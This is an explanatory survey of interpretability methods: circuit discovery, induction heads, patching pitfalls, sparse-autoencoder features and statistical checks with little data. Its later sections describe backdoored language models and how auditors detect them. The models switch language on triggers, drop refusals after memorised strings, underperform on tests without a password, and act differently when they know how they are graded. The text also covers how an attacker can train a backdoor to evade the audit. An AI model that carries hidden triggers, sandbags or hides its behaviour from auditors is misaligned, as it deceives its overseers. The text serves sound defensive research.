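### How the prompts shape a circuit

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP layers process each token separately. To find the heads and MLP layers behind a task, researchers usually follow these steps:

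1. Write prompts for the task, each with an altered partner that has a different answer.
2. Run the model on a prompt, patch in one component's activation from the partner, and measure how much the output changes.
3. Keep the components with the largest effects, then look for earlier components that feed into them.
4. Ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the rest can still do the task.

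The prompts influence all four steps. A component can show an effect in step 2 only if its activation differs between the prompt and its partner. The replacement activations in steps 2 and 4 come from prompts, and the prompts in step 4 usually follow the same templates as those in step 1.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes an automated version that finds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and keeps the components that appear in at least a share P of them. With P = 0.9, it would drop a component that the model needs on only 5% of the prompts. The method then tests the combined circuit on 200 other prompts for the same task. This test guards against a circuit that fits only the first 1,000 prompts, but it doesn't show that the circuit works on ordinary writing.

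### Induction heads on random tokens and on web text

Induction heads are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads as heads that do both on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Random tokens are useful because the model can't predict them from patterns in ordinary language.

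In the standard account, a "previous-token head" in an early layer records at B's position that the preceding token was A. When A appears again, the induction head uses that record to attend to B and copy it. So once "Dursley" has appeared in a story, the model can complete "Durs" with "ley".

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted synthetic token sequences no better than chance after their induction heads were ablated. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. The paper's only check on natural language used a simple sentence construction.

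Two studies tested the standard account on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Each used a small model with two attention layers and no MLP layers, trained on similar text. The first used a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which treats an explanation as a claim about which activations don't matter. If the claim is right, replacing those activations with ones from another text should not change the model's behaviour.

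In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the induction heads received activations from an unrelated text. Restoring only the information that the standard account says the heads use recovered 35% of that increase.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, ran a similar test with path patching, which replaces the information travelling along chosen routes through the model. They measured

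proportion explained = 1 − (average change in loss under the account) / (average change in loss if the induction heads don't matter).

The standard account explained 28.2%. Both teams then added further sources of information.

| Account of what the induction heads use | Causal scrubbing | Path patching |
|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% | 28.2% |
| Adding other first-layer routes from the same tokens | 62% | 48.6% |
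| Adding the last few tokens before each match | 76% | 55.2% |
| Final account | 86% | 73.5% |

The columns are not directly comparable. The causal scrubbing test covered only tokens after which induction tends to be useful, while the path patching test covered every token. Causal scrubbing also compared average losses, so an account that made some predictions better and others worse could score too well. Path patching measured the absolute change for each token, so such errors could not cancel out. The final accounts also differ in what they add.

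The last improvement in the path patching study came from "parroting", a behaviour that the standard account of induction heads leaves out. One of the two induction heads also raises the probability of earlier words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding words match. A repeated random sequence would be unlikely to reveal parroting, because every token in its second half has appeared before and both behaviours favour the right answer.

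The heads that researchers identify on random tokens also matter on web text, but the simple description of how they work captures only about a third of their effect there. An analyst who had only random tokens would therefore have missed much of what these heads do.

### The indirect-object circuit and its templates

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

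They found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared before, others stop later heads from attending to "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Induction heads help locate the repeated name, so here they supply a position instead of predicting the next token. An analyst would not have learned about this role by studying induction heads on random tokens.

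When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. They replaced the ablated heads' activations with averages from prompts that had the same template but three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar and removes the repeated name. In a harder test, they ablated the same heads in both the circuit and the full model. For the worst sets of heads, the circuit's logit difference was as much as 3.09 away from the full model's, so the circuit was incomplete even on its own templates.

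The circuit did help predict a failure on new prompts. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating both should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 prefer "John" 23% of the time. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, GPT-2 made errors only 0.4% of the time, so the extra sentence alone did not explain the failures.

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on 200 such prompts of each kind. The table shows the average logit difference in favour of the right name.

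| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong name repeated | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Each name appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Right name three times, wrong name twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit did better than the full model when both names repeat, although it should have failed. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. On the original templates, only the second "John" sends important information to the heads that detect repeats, so the circuit leaves out the connections from other words. On the new prompts, the ablation blocked information from the second "Mary" to those heads. The circuit therefore always suppressed "John", while several of the same heads in the full model responded about equally to both names.

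The test created this spurious mechanism, and the original templates could never have exposed it. Comparing the circuit with the full model revealed the problem, but an analyst who checked only whether the circuit still gave the right answer would have thought it carried over perfectly.

Searching again on the new prompts found the same 26 heads and all 110 of their original connections, plus 10 or 20 new connections from the repeats of "Mary". But these prompts also came from templates and differed from the originals by only a sentence or two, so the result doesn't show what the heads do in ordinary writing.

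### One head's role across a whole corpus

Two heads in the indirect-object circuit appeared to work against it by lowering the probability of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads make the model less overconfident. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, across OpenWebText and found a more general role. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and makes it less likely. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely.

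McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, and 80% of the sample fitted this description. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across the corpus remained.

This also explains the puzzling behaviour on the templates. The name movers predict "Mary", a name that has already appeared, so head 10.7 suppresses it. The effect is real, but the templates made a generally useful head look as if it hindered the model. The same mechanism accounts for some of the model's apparent backup behaviour. When researchers ablate the name movers, the two suppressing heads have less to suppress, which explains 39% of the model's recovery.

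Much of the hypothesis could have come from the weights alone, which show what the head does to a token but not how often the model does this on real text. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would do if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. On OpenWebText, the same was true in 78% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

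*Talking Heads* (2024) recovers the connections of the indirect-object circuit from the weights, without any prompts. The same method suggested a new circuit, which seems to retrieve relevant information from earlier in a text. The researchers ran the model on OpenWebText in preliminary tests of what this circuit does.

### Whether circuits carry over to other prompts

More recent studies disagree about how much a circuit changes with the wording of a prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examined how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. It found that circuits from two groups of templates had almost no connections in common, and concluded that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found much greater overlap in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that rates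 sentences. For one rating task, the circuits found before and after rewording the instructions had a 74.9% overlap in connections. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65–70%, so rewording changed the circuit no more than choosing different examples did.

Several sets of components may be sufficient for the same answer, so little overlap between circuits doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms. In one example from *Query Circuits* (2025), a standard method found no small working circuit for an indirect-object prompt, but circuits found on paraphrases of it restored the right answer on the original prompt.

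High overlap doesn't prove the mechanism is the same either. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-2's indirect-object circuits fall into groups by prompt structure, and that heads receive different signals in different groups. Models also reused components across languages, but the signals between those components were often specific to one language.

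Applying a circuit to new text is therefore a better test than counting shared connections. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that an agreement circuit found on templates also worked on naturalistic sentences and with new nouns and verbs. Sentences with an adverb added just before the verb were an exception. In *Discursive Circuits* (2025), circuits for relations between statements were found on one annotated corpus and also worked on a corpus of another genre and on two that used different annotation schemes. With about 200 connections, they did nearly as well as circuits found on the new corpora. Both results are encouraging, but the tasks were narrow.

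A circuit sometimes fails to carry over to new text because the model cannot do the task there. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), models that did not use their circuit for numerical sums on problems written in words almost always failed those problems, though using the circuit did not guarantee success. If a circuit is inactive on new text, analysts should therefore check that the model can still do the task before concluding that it uses another mechanism.

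*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) identified a circuit on lists of examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, then replaced the symbols with meaningful words. The part of the computation that uses the words' meanings runs outside the circuit, and the original prompts missed it because arbitrary symbols lack the information it needs. Removing most of the MLP layers outside the circuit worsened predictions by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels, compared with 1.1 with symbols.

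### Switching on a dormant pathway

An intervention can itself create a misleading result, even on a natural prompt. Patching a single direction, instead of a whole component, mixes the activations from two inputs. If a and b are a component's activations on prompts A and B, and v is a direction of length 1, patching from A into B gives

b + [v · (a − b)] v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can activate a pathway that ordinary inputs leave dormant. Its simplest example is a network with three hidden units, h = (x, 0, x), and the output 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x, which it receives through the third unit. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second would have one but is always zero.

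Suppose the input is 1, and the analyst patches in activations from the input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the variation in the first unit to switch on the second, but the analyst might mistakenly conclude that this direction carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They optimised a direction in one MLP layer so that patching it would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. They did the same in the residual stream, where earlier work suggested the model does carry information about the order of the names.

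| What they patched | Average fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| The optimised MLP direction | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that cannot affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
| The optimised residual-stream direction | 140.7% |

A fall above 100% means the model generally came to prefer the other name. Patching the MLP direction had a sizeable effect, even though patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself eliminated most of this effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the patch activated a dormant pathway. They acknowledge that the layer could instead contain two real signals that normally cancel out, but consider this unlikely.

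Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling such effects illusions in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the effects reflect how networks spread information over many units, and that the test can reject sound directions. For example, they apply the test to the third unit of the three-unit network, which does carry the signal. Without the part that can't affect the output, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

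That calculation doesn't rescale the shortened direction to length 1. Rescaling it brings the output back to 5, but the misleading direction also gives 5 when rescaled, so this network can't show whether the test works. The broader objection still applies, because a direction the model uses may also vary in ways that don't affect later layers.

Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. The original paper had already argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. That experiment optimised each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction may simply force one answer and needs testing on facts not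 used in the optimisation.

Patching the whole component is a useful check. If patching an optimised direction changes the answer but patching in the component's full activation from another real input does not, there is only weak evidence that the model uses that direction on real data.

### Features that detect a backdoor without controlling it

A feature can also respond reliably to real inputs without controlling the output. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this using the backdoors that switch the Gaperon models' output to French or German. They trained SAEs on attention head outputs, MLP layers and the residual stream, then looked for latents that fired on the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or text from the training mixture.

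They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent fires on every triggered prompt and never on the others. They then ablated the selected latents to see whether the model stopped switching language, and added a latent's direction to prompts without the trigger to see whether the model switched.

In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, all three locations contained latents with an F1 at or near 1.0. One SAE trained on attention outputs had a perfect detector for the French trigger. However, ablating its selected latents had no effect, and adding a latent's direction produced French only 1% of the time. In the residual stream, ablation cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%, and adding one latent's direction produced French on 89% of prompts. These are the best results from many training runs, so a typical SAE would do worse.

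For German, ablating residual-stream latents reduced the rate from 92% to zero, but adding a single direction almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suspect this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training text. So a latent can be necessary but not sufficient for a behaviour.

At the model's final layer, the best French latent fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but ablating the selected latents there did not reduce how often the model produced French. The best latent mostly promoted common French words, so it probably reflected an output language that earlier layers had already determined.

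Ablation also had a larger effect when more of the SAE's training data contained a trigger. When the share was about 0.02%, ablation in the same middle layer lowered the rate of French by at most 38 percentage points and German by at most 5. When the researchers raised the share to about 1%, the largest reductions were 79 points for French and 92 for German.

Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on text with no triggers, which is closer to the position of an analyst who samples from a suspect model that doesn't leak its trigger. These SAEs still learned latents that could switch the output to French or German on more than 90% of prompts. But replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions cut the backdoors' success rates to 16% for French and zero for German, even before any latents were ablated. The SAEs had captured the model's ability to change language but not the connection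 between the trigger and that ability. In a later layer, where the backdoors survived reconstruction, ablation lowered the success rate from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. However, they used triggered prompts to choose which latents to ablate, and an analyst who doesn't know the trigger can't do that.

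## Checking a finding with little or no real data

Most of the tests so far compared a finding with something the analyst usually lacks, such as the implanted trigger or a large corpus of real text. Someone who has found a mechanism on generated inputs may have a small real sample, public data of a similar kind, or no data at all. The same procedure works in all three cases, and the analyst stops when the data run out:

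1. Write the finding down as a prediction, such as "this unit fires on photographs that show fur, and raises the score for 'dog'".
2. Run the checks that need no data, and drop the findings that fail.
3. Test the rest on at least two public collections.
4. Use the real sample last, and only to test predictions that are already fixed.

The real sample comes last because using it to choose between candidates spoils it as a test. If an analyst tests 300 meaningless features at the usual 5% level, about 15 will pass by chance, and the analyst can detect these false positives only with fresh data.

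### Checks that need no data

The easiest check is to repeat the analysis with another random seed and another generator. For images, this means new starting noise and a different regulariser, and for text, new openings and a different temperature. A pattern that disappears was probably an accident of one run, while the first run may have missed any new pattern that appears. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because every run uses the same model weights. Repeating the search on the silent units that Geirhos and colleagues built would probably produce the same misleading picture, and the two SAEs that Cho and colleagues compare can both reflect the same quirk of the sampled text.

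Testing on random inputs can expose features that respond to almost anything, but it misses spurious features that don't activate on noise. A real feature can also have the wrong description. Ma and Liang found that just 30 tokens accounted for more than half of a feature's total activation in 30% to 78% of supposed reasoning features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. An analyst can make the same measurement on sampled text. A high share is a reason to test whether those tokens alone activate the feature. The description could still be wrong if the share is low, because the feature could be responding to a grammatical pattern.

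Causal tests show whether a feature affects the output when it is active. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe two that need little or no data. One calculates

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v),

where v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the result into a score for each token. The tokens with the highest scores are those the feature promotes most directly. The other test raises the feature's activation while the model reads 32 short prompts, and records which tokens' scores change most. The prompts came from The Pile, but an analyst could try sampled text instead.

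A list of the tokens a feature promotes also gives some information about the inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model turn the lists from both tests into a description. A second model then used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation than the other five. For SAE features in Gemma 2's residual stream, these descriptions passed 53% of the time, only 3.5 percentage points less often than descriptions based on real activating text. For neurons in a Llama 3.1 chat model, they passed 72% of the time, compared with 86% for descriptions based on real text. A useless description would pass at most about half the time, and less often for features that rarely fire.

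A feature's inputs and outputs can also each show only part of what it does. One feature in the study fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but promotes words about war. Together, the inputs and outputs suggest that the feature relates to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Without real data, an analyst can reject a finding but can't confirm it. A causal test on generated inputs can show that a feature has no effect, but it can't show that real data ever activates the feature. For example, the reconstructed triggers for the Trojan Attack networks worked, but largely through different neurons than the attacker's triggers did. These checks also can't reveal a mechanism that no generated input activates.

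### Public data of a similar kind

Public data can show whether any natural inputs activate a feature, which rules out many spurious findings. But results also differ between real datasets.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same network twice and changed only the photographs. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The researchers used two collections in which people had labelled the objects, ADE20k and Pascal, and gave each neuron the label that best matched its activations. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. Neuron 239 was a pool-table detector according to ADE20k and a horse detector according to Pascal. (Some other changes were harmless, such as "plant" becoming "potted plant".)

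They also used each collection to find a direction in the network's activations for each of 32 concepts. The directions separated photographs with the concept from those without it fairly well, but the two directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, and a method can use only the labels in its collection. A neuron might also respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found that the label from the other collection usually scored too low to count as a match.

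BERT's neuron 221 is a similar case in text. It seemed to detect questions about songs in one corpus and dated events in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked for trends that held in all four of their collections, using 915 words common to all of them. In any single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, but only about 1.6% of pairs had a steady trend in the same direction in all four. Chance would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of pairs in one collection but almost never in four at once, so these few trends are probably real.

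A test on one public collection isn't enough to call a feature spurious or to trust it. It is fairer to compare how often findings from generated inputs fail on a public collection with how often findings from another public collection fail on it. If the rates are similar, using generated inputs did no more harm than using a different real dataset.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend test data that resembles the network's training data. An analyst who has never seen the training data can only guess which collection resembles it, but can measure whether the network treats generated and public inputs differently. Bolukbasi and colleagues trained a linear classifier that used only BERT's activations to identify, with high accuracy, which collection a sentence came from. If a similar classifier easily separates generated from public inputs, descriptions based on one set may not hold for the other.

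Public data can't reveal a mechanism that depends on material found only in the private training set. For example, a network trained on one hospital's scans may respond to that hospital's markings, which no public scan would contain.

### Comparing a suspect model with a reference model

Haselhorst and colleagues designed activation-matched finetuning to find hidden behaviour that the auditor doesn't already suspect. It requires a clean public model, called the anchor, and a collection of ordinary prompts. They trained the anchor until its activations on roughly 10,000 such prompts resembled the suspect model's, by minimising

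average over x of Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖².

Here r_l(x) and s_l(x) are the layer-l activations of the anchor and the suspect at the last token of prompt x. The trained anchor becomes the reference model. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's usual processing but not its hidden behaviour.

The auditor then runs other prompts through both models and ranks them by how much the activations still differ. One score sums 1 minus the cosine similarity across all layers. Prompts related to the trigger should score highly even if they don't activate the backdoor. The Harry Potter backdoor responds only to users who express an obsession with Harry Potter, but a group of prompts that were merely about Harry Potter ranked first.

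Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, then rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour. The table shows nDCG, which measures how close the rankings came to the ideal order. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the groups at the top count most.

| What sets off the hidden behaviour | Random order | Full ranking | Top ten only |
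|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| User in emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Federal employee asking about policy | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| The DEPLOYMENT string | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Politically sensitive topics (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Politically sensitive topics (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice test without a password | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
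| Knowing how a program will grade the answer | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method beat a random order for every model, but an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have found nothing relevant for DeepSeek. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the model that got it had only one relevant group and its final training had consisted almost entirely of tasks of that kind. Any effect of the training would have pushed that group to the top. The researchers also asked for a few groups close to the triggers because they assumed any large collection would contain some.

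Triggers without meaning are harder to locate. Two of the models drop their refusals when a prompt ends in a memorised string. The top groups for these models were requests for help with things like explosives and cyberattacks, which suggests that someone had tampered with refusal but doesn't help identify the string. The evidence of tampering is also uncertain, because the anchor was a separately trained chat model, which would differ somewhat in what it refuses even without tampering.

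The scores depend heavily on the choice of anchor. With a Llama anchor instead of a Qwen one, the full-ranking scores for two Qwen backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top-ten scores fell to 0.13 or less. The ordinary prompts matter too, because a reference trained on prompts that set off the behaviour would learn it, and the difference would disappear. An analyst without such prompts could try sampling some from the suspect, but a backdoored model may leak its trigger into them.

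An attacker can also train the suspect to stay close to the anchor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and concluded that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor. In the strongest version, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place and the backdoor worked 13% of the time. But a milder version moved the group to 31st place while the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, which may be enough for some attackers.

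The method can therefore point to mechanisms that generated inputs missed. It doesn't identify the features involved, so the analyst still has to find them and run causal tests. The ranking alone can't confirm or rule out a backdoor, because a clean model also has top-ranked items, and a backdoored model may have nothing suspicious near the top.

### A small real sample

Suppose the analyst obtains 10,000 real tokens and the feature never fires on them. If it fires on a share p of all tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, the analyst finds the p that makes this chance 5%. For a sample of n tokens,

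p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for medical trials in which no patient has a particular adverse event. It calculates p, an upper bound on the event's true rate, and also applies to a feature that fires on none of n sampled tokens. A common shortcut, which *Missing data as data* calls the rule of three, is 3/n. With n = 10,000, p is about 0.0003, so the feature probably fires on fewer than 3 in 10,000 tokens.

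That is rare for an SAE feature. Even the unstable features in the GPT-2 SAEs fired about 18 times in 10,000 tokens on average. If the analyst has 300 silent features and wants all their limits to hold at once, replacing 0.05 with 0.05/300 raises each limit to about 9 in 10,000.

Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, which weakens the result. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) found that, in two language models, the activations of later tokens stayed more aligned than usual with an SAE feature's direction after the feature fired. This effect faded more slowly in natural documents than in text made of sentences from different documents, so it partly reflects what the whole document is about. It also lasted much longer for some features than for others. Fifty tokens from a document about football are therefore poor evidence about a feature for legal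 language.

Researchers who survey patients from the same clinic or students from the same class have a similar problem. They divide the sample size by the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

1 + ρ(m − 1),

where m is the number of observations in each group and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the 10,000 tokens come from 20 documents of 500 tokens each. If ρ is 0.01, the design effect is about 6, and the sample is worth roughly 1,670 independent tokens. The limit rises from 0.03% to 0.18%. If ρ is 0.1, the sample is worth only 196 tokens and the limit is 1.5%.

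This correction is only rough, and the analyst can't estimate ρ from a feature that never fired. Counting documents instead of tokens avoids the need to estimate ρ. If the feature fires in none of 20 independent documents, the analyst can be 95% confident that it fires in fewer than 14% of documents of that length. Taking one token from each of 10,000 documents would restore the original limit of 3 in 10,000.

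A feature that never fires on a sample of data may still be able to fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took SAE features from Gemma 2 that had never fired on a large dataset and wrote prompts based on the tokens each feature promotes. These prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9% of the MLP features. Most of the successful prompts were only a start marker and a single token, so real text may never activate these features.

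A sparse autoencoder (SAE) sometimes finds few features because many of its latents are dead, meaning that they never activate. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that around 75% of an SAE's latents died in one layer of ESM3, a protein model. When the average activation is far from zero, some latents start with a large negative value on every input and never recover. Initialising the SAE's offset at the centre of the activations kept nearly all the latents alive. An analyst who finds few features on real data should therefore check the SAE before concluding that the network has few.

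If the feature does fire, the analyst can test its description. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a score from a small sample can be from its true value. When the analyst picks the best of |C| candidate labels, the error in a label's accuracy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

√(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n).

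With 1,000 candidate labels, 1,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the possible error is 0.07. For intersection over union, n is only the number of photographs on which the unit fires or the label applies. If there are 50 of these, the possible error is 0.33, so a measured score of 0.5 is consistent with a true score anywhere from 0.17 to 0.83. Accuracy is a poor guide to rare features, even though its possible error is smaller, because a label that never applies is 95% accurate for a unit that fires on 5% of photographs.

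Yan and colleagues also suggest resampling. The analyst draws 100 new samples from the original one, with replacement, and labels the unit using each one. The analyst then lists the labels, starting with the most frequent, until the list covers 95 of the 100 runs. A long list means the sample isn't enough to determine what the unit detects. But the method assumes the original sample came from the right distribution. Resampling generated inputs would show only how stable the label is on those inputs.

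An analyst who has photographs of a known class can also run the path-similarity check on an optimised image and repeat any ablation on the photographs. None of these checks will find a missed mechanism that is very rare.

### The strongest claim the data allow

The table gives the most an analyst can claim if the finding passes every check that the available data allow.

| Finding | Small real sample | Public data only | No data |
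|---|---|---|---|
| A feature fires on generated inputs | It also fires on real data, at an estimated frequency | It also fires on natural inputs in the collections tested | The network can activate it, and it recurs across seeds and generators |
| A feature is silent on the inputs tested | It fires on fewer than about 3/n of real inputs, where n counts independent inputs | The same limit, but only for those collections | Nothing about real data |
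| A description of what a unit detects | It predicts real activations, within the sampling error | It predicts activations in several collections | It is a hypothesis that generated counterexamples have not refuted |
| A circuit or causal effect | It has a measured effect on real inputs like those in the sample | It has that effect on similar inputs | It affects the output on generated inputs |
| A reconstructed trigger | It sets off the behaviour on real inputs, but may not be the attacker's trigger | It does so on similar inputs; if a clean earlier version ignores it, later training probably created the weakness | The network can produce the behaviour |
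| No backdoor found | Hidden behaviour that the tests would recognise occurs on fewer than about 3/n of real inputs | With a suitable anchor, no suspicious group of prompts stood out | The searches tried did not find one |
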